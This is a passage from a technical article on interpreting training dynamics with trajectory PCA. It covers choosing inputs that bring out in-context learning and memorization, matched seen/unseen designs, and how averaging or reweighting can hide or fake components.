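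For multiplication, Xu averaged the squared changes over all pairs with the same product, arranged the averages in order of the product, and used a Fourier transform to measure how much of the variation across them belonged to a single regular wave. No clear wave appeared in any of the three leading directions. The strongest frequency in each accounted for at most 11% of the power, and it differed between directions.

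Xu then regrouped the pairs by discrete logarithm. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition modulo 96. With this grouping, all three directions peaked at the same frequency, 29. For the leading direction, the strongest frequency's share of the spectral power rose from 5% to 32%. An even spread would give each frequency about 2%.

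Two thirds of the power still lay at other frequencies, so the dominant wave is far from a complete description. As a control, Xu applied the same regrouping to addition, where it cut the concentration to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its original value. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the lesser ones, and none of the five groupings Xu tried for x² + y² produced a dominant wave.

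Regrouping the multiplication pairs by discrete logarithm only changes the order of the groups. Apart from pairs that contain a zero, which has no discrete logarithm, two pairs have the same product exactly when their exponents have the same sum modulo 96. The groups keep the same members, but those for the products 1, 5, 25 and 28 are now adjacent. This order affects a Fourier transform but not G, which is a sum. If an analyst used these groups as strata in trajectory PCA, the two labellings would give identical components under any weights. The new order could help only afterwards, when the analyst looks for a pattern in the loadings.

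## Which inputs bring out in-context learning?

Weighting can only make a behaviour more prominent if the inputs elicit it. In-context learning covers several behaviours, including copying a surname from earlier in a page, working out a task from five examples, and predicting the end of a long document better than its beginning. Recent experiments show that a model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so what a component tracks depends on which of them the inputs test.

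### The turn in the training path

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used trajectory PCA in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) while studying how transformers learn to copy. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier positions to the current one. An induction head is one that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

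The researchers ran every checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts, each 512 tokens long. They say only that the texts were randomly selected from the dataset, so it is unclear whether the models had trained on them. They saved the loss at all 512 positions, but for PCA they kept one random position per text, the same one for every model, so each checkpoint was represented by 10,000 losses. About nine in ten of these positions would come after the first 50 tokens, so most predictions were made with plenty of context.

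They then fitted a single PCA to 12 small models with one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each, or 2,400 lists of losses in all. They fitted a separate PCA to six larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters and 14 or 15 checkpoints each. On a plot of the first two components, the path of every model with more than one layer turned abruptly in the window when induction heads formed, but the paths of the one-layer models did not turn.

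One-layer models are a useful comparison because induction normally takes two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, and the second uses this to find the right place to copy from. To check that depth itself wasn't the cause, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that a single head could match on the previous token. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning.

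A turn alone would be weak evidence, since random walks also produce turns. The joint fit adds another complication, because centring subtracts a mean over all 12 models, so lasting differences between shallow and deep models count as variance. A test on the small models gives better evidence. The researchers subtracted the 10,000 losses at the start of the window from those at the end to get a direction of change, then removed attention heads one at a time. Removing an induction head moved the losses back along that direction.

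They also looked at individual tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter book. The loss fell on repeated phrases such as "The Dursleys". It rose on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley" and the model predicted that name again. Copying can therefore change the loss on unrepeated tokens too, which complicates any comparison of repeated and unrepeated text.

### The late-minus-early score

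Olsson and colleagues chose the window using a separate measure, the in-context learning score, which is the average loss at token 500 minus the average loss at token 50. The extra context reduced the loss by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the window and by about 0.4 nats after it. A reduction of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, in the geometric mean.

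The benefit then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models still had lower losses throughout, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't measure. In-context learning may also have kept developing while the score was flat, because the loss at token 50 continued to fall and any further gain from context started from a lower baseline.

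The score also doesn't show where the benefit comes from, since a few copied names could account for most of it. Finding the source requires more specific inputs.

### Probes and their shortcuts

Each type of input rules out some ways of doing well without the behaviour of interest.

| Inputs | Shortcut ruled out | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text grouped by position | Improvement that is equal at all positions | Any benefit from more context, including copying and knowing the topic |
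| Natural positions whose answer occurred earlier, with matched controls | Token frequency and position | Copying in ordinary text |
| Repeated random tokens | Grammar, common phrases and memorized text | Exact copying |
| Few-shot tasks whose examples never contain the answer | Copying the answer from the prompt | Inferring a task and applying it |
| Classification with new classes or swapped labels | Label associations stored in the parameters | Learning a new rule from the prompt |

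Repeated token pairs in natural text are often common phrases, such as "of the". A model can predict "the" after "of" without looking back at an earlier occurrence. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a repeated pair as induction only if its second token follows its first at most 5% of the time in the data.

Random tokens remove such phrases, but a model can still lower its loss on them without induction. Suppose a sequence contains 25 different random tokens, then repeats them in the same order. A model that has learned only that tokens in the prompt tend to recur could spread its probability evenly over the 25, for a loss of ln 25, or 3.2. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,304 gives a loss of 10.8, so most of the possible drop requires no knowledge of the order. The scrambled control, which shuffles the 25 tokens in the second half,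 allows this shortcut but not exact copying, so the difference in loss between the two versions measures induction.

Recording every position may also produce a leading component that mainly reflects word frequency, so it is better to use only the second half of the sequence. Random tokens are mostly rare, so their average loss in the first half rises from 10.8 to about 12.3 under the Zipf formula when a model learns the unigram distribution.

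A random-token probe can also miss copying that is specific to certain tokens. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) used a small transformer and artificial sequences in which each trigger token was always followed by the same token within a sequence. The induction head was active only on the triggers if they were the same in every sequence, but on every repeated token if they were random.

Few-shot prompts give several examples of a task and then a new case. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo". *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) calls such a task abstractive because the answer isn't in the prompt. But if a task has only a few possible answers, one of the examples may contain the right one by chance, and a model can do well by repeating labels it has seen. The paper therefore adds a version in which no example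 has the same answer as the new case. A model that has never learned the capital of Egypt will still fail, even if it understands the task.

Classification with new classes removes most of the need for stored knowledge. The prompt might contain two groups of invented words, each with an arbitrary label that changes from prompt to prompt. A model can still solve this by finding the most similar example and copying its label, which is close to induction. Swapped labels contradict what the model learned in training, for instance by labelling every favourable review "negative". The difference between the logits of the two labels then shows whether the prompt or the training has more influence on the answer. A model that gives the usual label may have failed to infer the new rule, or it may have inferred it but relied more on the old one.

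Shuffling labels at random provides a control for few-shot prompts because, unlike swapping them consistently, it leaves no rule to learn.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. The researchers found them by taking a head's average output on intact few-shot prompts, inserting it into prompts with shuffled labels, and measuring how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. They identified induction heads by their attention on 50 random tokens repeated twice.

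In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no members in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads tended to have high induction scores, around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads. Removing the top induction heads would therefore also remove some heads that carry task information. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

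They measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on the late-minus-early difference in loss, although the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so this difference between them may not appear in the small networks that researchers often use for PCA.

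*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that three heads in GPT-J with a relatively large effect on few-shot tasks also showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, but several other important heads did not.

In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. These times are rough because Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, then rose gradually. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which led the researchers to speculate that induction helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. Removing heads from a finished model can't show whether this is true, because a mechanism may be necessary during training but not afterwards.

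### Training with less copying

Şahin and colleagues tested the role of copying by changing the training. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the same context. The repeated text stays in the input, but the model isn't directly trained to predict it. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

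| Accuracy | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 abstractive tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 abstractive tasks, answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard prompts | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, answer excluded from examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The few-shot figures come from the end of training, at step 19,900, with five examples per prompt. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, which was 93.5% accurate at step 5,000. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens HAPAX excluded, not how many. When the examples did not include the answer, few-shot accuracy emerged at similar times in the two models.

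On the sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the examples no longer contained the answer, so most of its apparent few-shot ability there came from repeating labels. PCA on the standard prompts could easily produce a component that reflects copying, which an analyst would mistake for learning the task.

The sudden rise of copying in normal training doesn't seem necessary for these few-shot tasks. But HAPAX didn't eliminate copying completely, so the experiment doesn't show that abstractive learning can happen without any. The main comparison used only one random seed per method, though two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

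Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the late-minus-early difference using only positions where copying could not give the right answer. Over all positions, the ordinary model improved suddenly, while the HAPAX model seemed to get worse during training. Over only the positions where copying could not work, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly.

Restricting the evaluation to uncopyable positions makes the late targets harder, because leaving out repeated pairs removes many more of the common pairs late in the text than early. For example, a pair of tokens that makes up 0.2% of all pairs, and occurs independently each time, has about a 9% chance of having occurred before position 50 and a 63% chance before position 500. The harder targets can hide some of the benefit of context, which is a reason to match the targets before comparing early and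 late text. They don't affect the comparison between the two models, which used the same positions.

### Training with more copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts copying exercises into natural training text. Each exercise has 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the original order, in reverse, or in one of those two orders picked by coin flip. At the start of training, half the natural texts came with an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero. The researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and gave each version the same number of updates.

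The exercises produced earlier and slightly broader induction activity across the layers of the two smaller models. They did not consistently improve performance on 14 standard few-shot benchmarks or on 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word. At a billion parameters, the best Bi-Induct version averaged 24.3 on the benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for natural text alone, and the natural-text model was clearly better on the simpler tasks.

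Sabry and Belz conclude that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity without reliably improving few-shot performance. The claim about induction activity is too strong for the largest models, where the natural-text model had earlier and higher peaks of induction activity than the Bi-Induct models. Twelve of its selected heads also had a positive copying score, compared with six for the forward-copying version. The results at this size are compatible with induction being useful for the simpler tasks. The evidence that extra induction doesn't help comes from the two smaller sizes.

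Removing the strongest induction heads from the largest models reduced accuracy on the simpler tasks by 19.5% in the natural-text model and 14.5% in the forward-copying model, relative to each intact model. Removing random heads reduced it by 4.0% and 2.6%. The extra exercises therefore didn't make the models more dependent on induction heads. However, these percentages are noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model increased its accuracy by 17%.

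Because a Bi-Induct model practises on repeated random tokens, PCA on such tokens would say little about its copying in natural text.

None of these studies applied trajectory PCA to its probes, but together they show that appearing on repeated random tokens is not enough to call a component "general in-context learning". "Copying" is a safer label until another test supports the broader one. Such a component could be large in normal training and much smaller under HAPAX, even though both models learn abstractive tasks at similar times. Şahin and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so researchers could test this prediction directly.

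### A matched design

A better analysis starts with natural held-out text and adds synthetic inputs only after fitting the components. The analyst picks one position in each text and records the loss there at every checkpoint. A target is repeated if the current token and the target have already appeared as a pair in the text, and unrepeated otherwise. The analyst applies the 5% limit to both groups to exclude common pairs.

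Each repeated target then needs an unrepeated partner from another text, preferably the same token type at a similar position. The current tokens should have similar frequencies too. This matching matters because repeated targets occur later in texts on average and include many names. The partner's target should also have occurred earlier in its own text, but after a different token. Otherwise the model might do better on the repeated target only because texts tend to mention the same people and things again.

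The current token of the unrepeated partner should not have appeared earlier in its text. If it had appeared earlier followed by a different token, as in "Mrs Potter", copying that token would make the prediction worse and exaggerate the contrast. The analyst can study such positions as a separate group.

Let rᵢ be the centred loss curve for the repeated target in pair i, and cᵢ the curve for its unrepeated partner. With equal weights, the temporal Gram matrix for M pairs is

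G = Σᵢ (rᵢrᵢᵀ + cᵢcᵢᵀ)

Exchanging rᵢ and cᵢ within a pair leaves G unchanged. The components therefore don't depend on which target is the repeated one, and the analyst can test for an effect of repetition afterwards. For a component with column u, the average difference is

D = (1/M) Σᵢ (rᵢ − cᵢ)ᵀu

If repetition made no difference and the matching were good, each term in the sum would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The analyst can flip the signs at random 10,000 times, recompute D each time without repeating the PCA, and count how often its absolute value is at least as large as the observed one.

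Suppose, for example, that ordinary learning follows a curve a and copying follows a curve b, and that the two curves are orthogonal and of length one. Every unrepeated target has cᵢ = a, and every repeated target has rᵢ = a + 0.5b. The first component then explains 95% of the variance and has a cosine of 0.26 with b, while the second explains 5% and has a cosine of 0.97 with b. Ignoring signs, D is 0.13 on the first component and 0.48 on the second, so the second component is mostly copying, but the first also contains some. The average of rᵢ − cᵢ is exactly 0.5b, so it is worth plotting next to the components.

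The analyst can now take the second halves of repeated random sequences and project their loss curves onto the same components. If zⱼ is the centred curve for synthetic position j, the share of the synthetic variance along u is

share = Σⱼ (zⱼᵀu)² / Σⱼ ‖zⱼ‖²

The analyst should also project the shuffled versions. A similar share for them would suggest that the model is using the shortcut of expecting any token from the prompt. If repetition has a clear effect in natural text and exact copying follows the same component, "copying" is a reasonable name for that component.

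Even a large share shows only that the timing is similar. If induction appeared as a single jump at step 1,000 of a Pythia run and the function-vector mechanism as another at step 16,000, their centred curves over the 154 released checkpoints would have a cosine of 0.62. The second curve would then account for 38% of the variance of the first. Real changes are more gradual, but the example shows how easily one mechanism's curve can project onto another's component.

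To justify a broader name, the analyst should also project few-shot prompts that exclude the answer, with shuffled-label prompts as a control. Even if the losses on the few-shot prompts follow the component, the model could have learned copying and few-shot learning separately at about the same time. To help distinguish this from a shared mechanism, the analyst can remove induction heads with low function-vector scores from a later checkpoint and check whether the losses on repeated text and the few-shot prompts both move back along the component. If only the losses on repeated text do, the component should still be called "copying".

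## Which inputs bring out memorization?

To detect memorization, an analyst needs inputs on which stored training data would help the model, and similar inputs on which it could not help. The right inputs depend on whether the model may have stored the wording of a text, a fact or a set of tasks.

### Text, facts and tasks

Verbatim recall means continuing a training text word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) counts a text as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always picking its most likely next token, produces exactly the next 32.

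A model can recall a fact without being prompted with the original wording. After training on a biography, it may give the person's birthplace in answer to a question that the biography never contained. Specialization to a finite set of tasks shows up on an even broader range of inputs. A network that has stored its training tasks predicts better on unseen examples of those tasks.

A model can be better at one kind of recall than another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted synthetic biographies into the training data of language models. They trained one model with 8 billion parameters on exact copies of each biography and another on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the model trained on paraphrases recovered the other details more accurately, at least for biographies repeated many times. An evaluation set made only of exact training text could easily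 fail to show this advantage.

| Behaviour | Inputs that call for it | Unseen counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The opening of a training text | The opening of a similar text that was not in training |
| Recall of facts | A question in new wording about a fact from training | The same question about a fact that was not in training |
| Specialization to tasks | New examples of a training task | Examples of a new task |

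### The loss without training

Since general learning also lowers the loss on training texts, researchers try to isolate *counterfactual memorization*, the part of the improvement that depends on training on that particular text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it by comparing models trained on different random subsets of the data:

mem(x) = E[performance on x, with x in training] − E[performance on x, without x in training]

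Suppose the loss on a text falls from 10.8 to 2.5 nats during training, but would have fallen to 2.7 if the model had never seen the text. Then 8.1 nats of the 8.3-nat drop come from general learning, and only 0.2 from memorization. PCA on this text's loss would almost entirely describe general learning.

Exact completion is better evidence, but it has the same weakness in a milder form. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that it assumes the model would have failed without training on the text. That assumption is reasonable for a long, complex passage but not for a short or simple one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a direct check of this assumption. The researchers took 1,000 sequences that the language model OLMo-2-1B had memorized, removed every exact copy from the training data, and tracked how many a newly trained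 model could complete. They note that many of the memorized documents were licences. A model could plausibly learn the wording of one licence from others that are nearly the same.

A single training run does not show what the loss on a seen text would have been if the model had not trained on it, so the analyst has to use unseen texts for comparison. These should come from the same source as the seen texts and have similar lengths and token frequencies, because all of these affect the loss. They should also be equally predictable, since otherwise the seen texts might have a lower loss just because they are easier. The analyst should measure predictability with a separate model that trained on neither set of texts, because matching on the final model's own loss would remove the effect of memorization.

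Randomly assigning which texts a model sees in training is safer than matching seen and unseen texts afterwards. Wei and colleagues describe a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as seen texts and later articles as unseen ones. Other researchers found that references to dates and events were enough to tell the two groups apart. For their own models, Wei and colleagues inserted each text a random number of times, sometimes zero.

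### Ridge regression and stored tasks

The clearest case of trajectory PCA tracking memorization is the study of regression transformers by Carroll and colleagues. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of an input x with eight coordinates and a number y, where y = t·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.125, and t was a hidden vector called the task. The networks had two layers and about 2.65 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps, and differed in M, the number of tasks on their training list.

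The researchers compared the networks with two ideal predictors. Each estimates t from the earlier pairs in the sequence and multiplies the estimate by the current x. The finite-task predictor, which they call dMMSE, knows the list of M tasks and averages over it:

t̂ = Σₘ pₘ tₘ, where pₘ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The sum over j covers the earlier pairs, and the weights pₘ add up to 1. A task gets a large weight if it fits those pairs well. The ridge predictor has no list. If the earlier inputs are the rows of X and the earlier answers form the vector Y, its estimate is

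t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Ridge regression gives the lowest expected error when the task can be any vector from a Gaussian distribution. When the tasks come from a finite list, the finite-task predictor does better, but a network can only match it by storing the tasks in some form.

Carroll and colleagues fitted the joint PCA described earlier to the networks' predictions on 512 new sequences from the shared task. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. The first component followed the loss on the shared task, so it mostly showed how far learning had progressed. The second correlated with the difference between ridge and the finite-task predictor. They left both ideal predictors out of the PCA and projected them onto the components afterwards, so neither affected the components.

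Networks with 128 tasks or fewer ended close to the finite-task predictor, and those with 362 or more ended close to ridge. Those with 182 and 256 tasks ended in between. For 16 to 128 tasks, the path on the second component first turned toward ridge, then moved away to the finite-task predictor.

The loss on new tasks supports this interpretation. It is lowest at about step 2,600 for the network with 16 tasks and about step 14,700 for the one with 128. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the network learns ridge first because it is the simpler solution, and later replaces it with the more accurate but more complex one.

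A rough calculation shows why the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to the second component. For a random x, two random tasks typically give values of y that differ by about 4, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.35. Two or three pairs are therefore enough to rule out most of a list of 128 tasks. Ridge can't do this, because three pairs constrain only three of the eight directions in t. After well over eight pairs, both predictors estimate the task fairly accurately and give nearly the same answer. An analyst who recorded only the last few predictions could therefore miss most of the change from ridge to the stored tasks.

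The 512 sequences were new, so these results are about memorization of tasks, not examples. A network can train on a task many times without memorizing it. The network with 32,768 tasks trained on about 153.6 million sequences, including roughly 4,700 from the shared task, and still behaved like ridge.

### Other tasks and input distributions

Carroll and colleagues suggest varying the inputs. A researcher could do this by running the same PCA on sequences from several training tasks and from new tasks. Nobody seems to have done this for the outputs of Carroll and colleagues' networks. *Structural Inference* (2025) is the closest study, and it applies a joint trajectory PCA to a small language model on several datasets. It measures susceptibilities, which describe how attention heads respond to a change in the data, so it doesn't show how the components of the outputs would change with the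 inputs.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found shifts between generalizing and memorizing predictors in three settings, including linear regression and classification. The researchers measured how close each network was to the two predictors instead of using PCA. Their method is simpler when both predictors are known in advance.

A network may memorize only some of its training tasks, which is also a reason to use more than one of them. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), each task was a chain, a random rule for which symbol follows another. At every checkpoint, the researchers compared the network's loss on each training chain with the loss of a general predictor. With about 256 chains or more, the network could memorize only some of them. The researchers extrapolated that with more than roughly 5,000 chains, it would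 memorize none. PCA on a single shared task could therefore show memorization or miss it, depending on whether the network had memorized that task.

The researchers warn that a network can beat the general predictor on a particular chain because of a bias in its predictions, without having memorized the chain. New chains would provide a control, because memorization can't explain an advantage on them.

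### Inserted strings

A *canary* is a distinctive string that researchers insert into training data to test whether the model stores it. Canaries are useful because general knowledge doesn't help to predict them. For example, a model that wasn't trained on a random six-digit code has a one in a million chance of predicting it, which corresponds to a total loss of 13.8 nats.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) tests canaries during fine-tuning. The researchers vary how often each canary appears, where it appears in the training sequence, and which other canaries surround it. They also fine-tune a baseline model without canaries. At evaluation, they can hide or replace the code in the input, because otherwise a component that seems to show memorization might only show the model copying the code from its input.

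*Memorization Sinks* (2025) warns that random strings used as canaries may be less representative of memorized documents than ordinary text is, so it compares them with children's stories repeated 128 times. *FictionalQA* (2025) instead uses invented documents that read like ordinary web text. Models almost never completed these documents exactly before fine-tuning, or at any step if the documents were held out. Exact completion is therefore good evidence that the model trained on a document. A drop in loss is weaker evidence, because the loss can also fall for general reasons.

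Passage length matters too. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares ordinary training with a method that also teaches models to fill in missing text. When prompted with the start of a passage, the fill-in models more often recovered short or partly matching spans, while the ordinary models more often assigned high confidence to long exact continuations. Comparing the models at only one length could therefore give the wrong impression of which memorized more.

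### Strata by number of copies

Wei and colleagues inserted each text into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though they used fewer levels for some smaller datasets. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows how well its final loss separated seen texts (inserted at least once) from unseen ones (inserted zero times). Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

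| Copies | Passages from unpopular books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Memorization is barely visible after a single copy. If the losses in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, 0.54 corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between their averages. An analyst would need roughly 940 texts per group for this difference to be three times its standard error. For book passages with 16 copies, about 24 per group would be enough. Most inputs in a PCA on randomly chosen training text will therefore show almost no memorization, unless the data has many duplicates.

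Copy counts aren't comparable between training runs. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies usually produced less memorization in a larger training corpus and more in a larger model. Batch size can also matter. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) varied it from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens while keeping the total training text constant. Larger batches increased verbatim memorization, most of all for sequences repeated more than 32 times.

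### Memorization across Pythia's checkpoints

Eichin and colleagues tracked memorization during the training of Pythia-1B. They selected 32 memorized sequences with up to five copies in the training data and 32 with more than five. Two control groups of the same size contained sequences with similar numbers of copies that the final model could not reproduce.

The loss on the heavily duplicated sequences diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on the rarer ones did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost double the figure for the controls. The model could reproduce many sequences in full only later, because a single wrong token makes a 32-token completion fail. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of the memorization happens early in training.

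This conclusion is doubtful for the rarer sequences. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps on shuffled data, so a sequence with five copies had about a 3% chance of appearing by step 1,000 and about a 30% chance by step 10,000. Most of these sequences could not have gained their early advantage from training on exact copies. Their wording may have been easier to predict, or the data may have contained near-duplicates that the copy count missed.

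The design can't rule out either explanation, because the researchers chose the memorized sequences by the model's final success on them and compared them with other training sequences, not unseen ones. For their analysis of individual updates, they also simulated each sequence's appearance at every checkpoint instead of finding when it actually occurred. In a PCA of these groups, a component that separated them might reflect predictability, even if it looked like memorization.

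An intervention gives better evidence that the model stored something specific. Eichin and colleagues identified a very small set of parameters that contributed most to learning the memorized sequences. Setting these parameters to zero made nearly all the sequences unrecoverable but changed the loss on the controls only modestly. An analyst could use the same test to check a suspected memorization component. If the component reflects memorization, zeroing those parameters should mostly reverse it on seen texts and leave unseen texts unaffected.

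### Alignment by training step

To find out when memorization begins, an analyst has to know when the model trained on each text. Lesci and colleagues used this information in earlier work on the Pythia models. Let Y_c be the average log-likelihood of a group of texts at checkpoint c, and let g be the step at which the model trained on the seen group. They estimate memorization as

[Y_c(seen) − Y_{g−1}(seen)] − [Y_c(unseen) − Y_{g−1}(unseen)]

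The first bracket is the improvement on the seen texts since just before the model trained on them, and the second is the improvement on unseen texts over the same period. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes they would have followed parallel trends, changing by the same amount, if the model hadn't trained on the seen texts. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. With this method, Lesci and colleagues found lasting memorization in the larger Pythia models but none in the smallest, which has 70 million parameters.

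The same alignment helps with PCA. Section two showed that if each text's output jumps at its own training step, the jumps together look like a random walk. If the rows of the table instead represent time since exposure, such as 5,000 steps before to 25,000 steps after, the jumps all fall at the same row, and if they have the same shape, they form a single component. The analyst needs to subtract the unseen texts' outputs at the original checkpoints before aligning the rows, because the aligned rows mix early and late stages of general learning.

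Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so aligning texts by exposure time can't show memorization that fades within a few hundred steps. If a text appears several times in the training data, an analyst can either align it by its first exposure or exclude it.

Wei and colleagues show that memorization depends on when the texts appear in training. They trained six models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during a particular half or quarter of training. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the final model had not retained them, and the intermediate checkpoints showed the forgetting. When they came only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than if they had been spread throughout. Trajectory PCA could show memorization rising and falling during training, which a test of the final model would miss.

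### PCA on paired differences

None of these studies of seen and unseen text appears to use trajectory PCA. Kishino and colleagues applied PCA to the log-likelihoods of Pythia checkpoints, but apparently not to compare seen with unseen texts. We can still work out what such an analysis would do.

Suppose each seen text has a matched unseen partner. Let sᵢ be the centred loss curve of the seen text in pair i, and uᵢ the curve of its partner. The analyst subtracts the curves before running PCA, so the temporal Gram matrix becomes

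G(diff) = Σᵢ (sᵢ − uᵢ)(sᵢ − uᵢ)ᵀ

Subtracting one text's loss from its partner's removes any change that affects both equally, such as learning the unigram distribution. Centring has already removed any constant difference in loss, so it doesn't matter if one text is always slightly easier than its partner by the same amount. But if the model learns the two texts' ordinary vocabulary or grammar at different times, neither step removes the resulting difference.

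For example, let a, b and m be three orthogonal curves of length one. Each text's curve includes 10a, which represents general learning, plus b times a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, which represents learning specific to that text. The curves of seen texts also include m, which represents memorization.

| Analysis | Variance from a, per pair | From b | From m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts, without subtraction | 200 | 2 | 1 |
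| Differences, with b unrelated within pairs | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Differences, with b correlated at 0.75 within pairs | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without subtraction, memorization accounts for only 1 of 203 units of variance, and about half of that unit merges into the first component. Subtraction raises its share to a third, but the first component is still b, so it would be wrong to call that component memorization because it came from seen-minus-unseen differences. Memorization becomes the first component, with two thirds of the variance, only when the texts are well matched.

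PCA alone can't detect this mistake because, as in the previous section's paired design, swapping the two texts in a pair leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. The analyst should run the same PCA on pairs of unseen texts, matched in the same way. In the example, these pairs contain b but not m. It also helps to plot the average of sᵢ − uᵢ, because the random amounts of b cancel and leave m. The sign-flipping test from the previous section can show whether that average is larger than expected by chance.

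Subtraction can also remove real memorization. If a model learns a fact from one text and the fact helps it predict the unseen partner, subtraction cancels the shared improvement. In a test of fact recall, the unseen partner should therefore not contain the same facts. Subtraction is harder with full logits than with losses, because the two texts have different contexts and their logits at a given position may not correspond.

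The Hubble models allow a stronger comparison. Wei and colleagues trained standard models without the inserted texts and otherwise similar models with them, and released the checkpoints of both. An analyst can run the same text through both models and subtract one model's outputs from the other's. This removes differences in difficulty between texts and makes full logits comparable. What remains comes from the insertions and from any other differences between the two training runs.

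Texts with zero copies show how large that divergence is. If a component reflects verbatim memorization, its average score difference should be near zero for those texts and larger for texts with more copies. Wei and colleagues' results suggest starting with texts that have at least 16 copies, because the difference in loss is already clear at that number.

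## How can reweighting hide a behaviour or create a false one?

Matched pairs and strata remove variance that the analyst doesn't want. The same operations can also remove the behaviour itself, or produce a component that reflects the weights more than the training run. Most of these failures follow from the algebra of G, and an analyst can catch many of them with a quick test. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a study is named.

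### Averaging before PCA

An analyst may average the curves in each stratum and run PCA on the averages to save storage or reduce noise. Suppose the loss falls by 1 nat on half of a stratum's inputs at one point in training and rises by 1 nat on the other half. The average is flat, so the stratum contributes nothing to G, although the loss changed on every input. PCA on the separate curves would put the whole change into one component, because opposite movements with the same timing add up there instead of cancelling.

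If fᵢ is the centred curve for input i and f̄ is the average of the n curves in the stratum, then

(1/n) Σᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ = f̄f̄ᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)(fᵢ − f̄)ᵀ

Averaging first keeps only f̄f̄ᵀ, so opposing changes in loss can mostly cancel even when the inputs aren't evenly split. If the loss falls by 1 nat on 60% of the inputs and rises by 1 nat on the other 40%, the average fall is 0.2 nats and only 4% of the variance remains. Kangaslahti and colleagues found opposing clusters of this kind in their Wikipedia model.

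Averaging full logits over contexts is probably worse. As a model learns to use context, it raises the logits of different tokens in different places, and averaging largely cancels these changes. The shift toward common tokens is similar everywhere, so it remains in the average.

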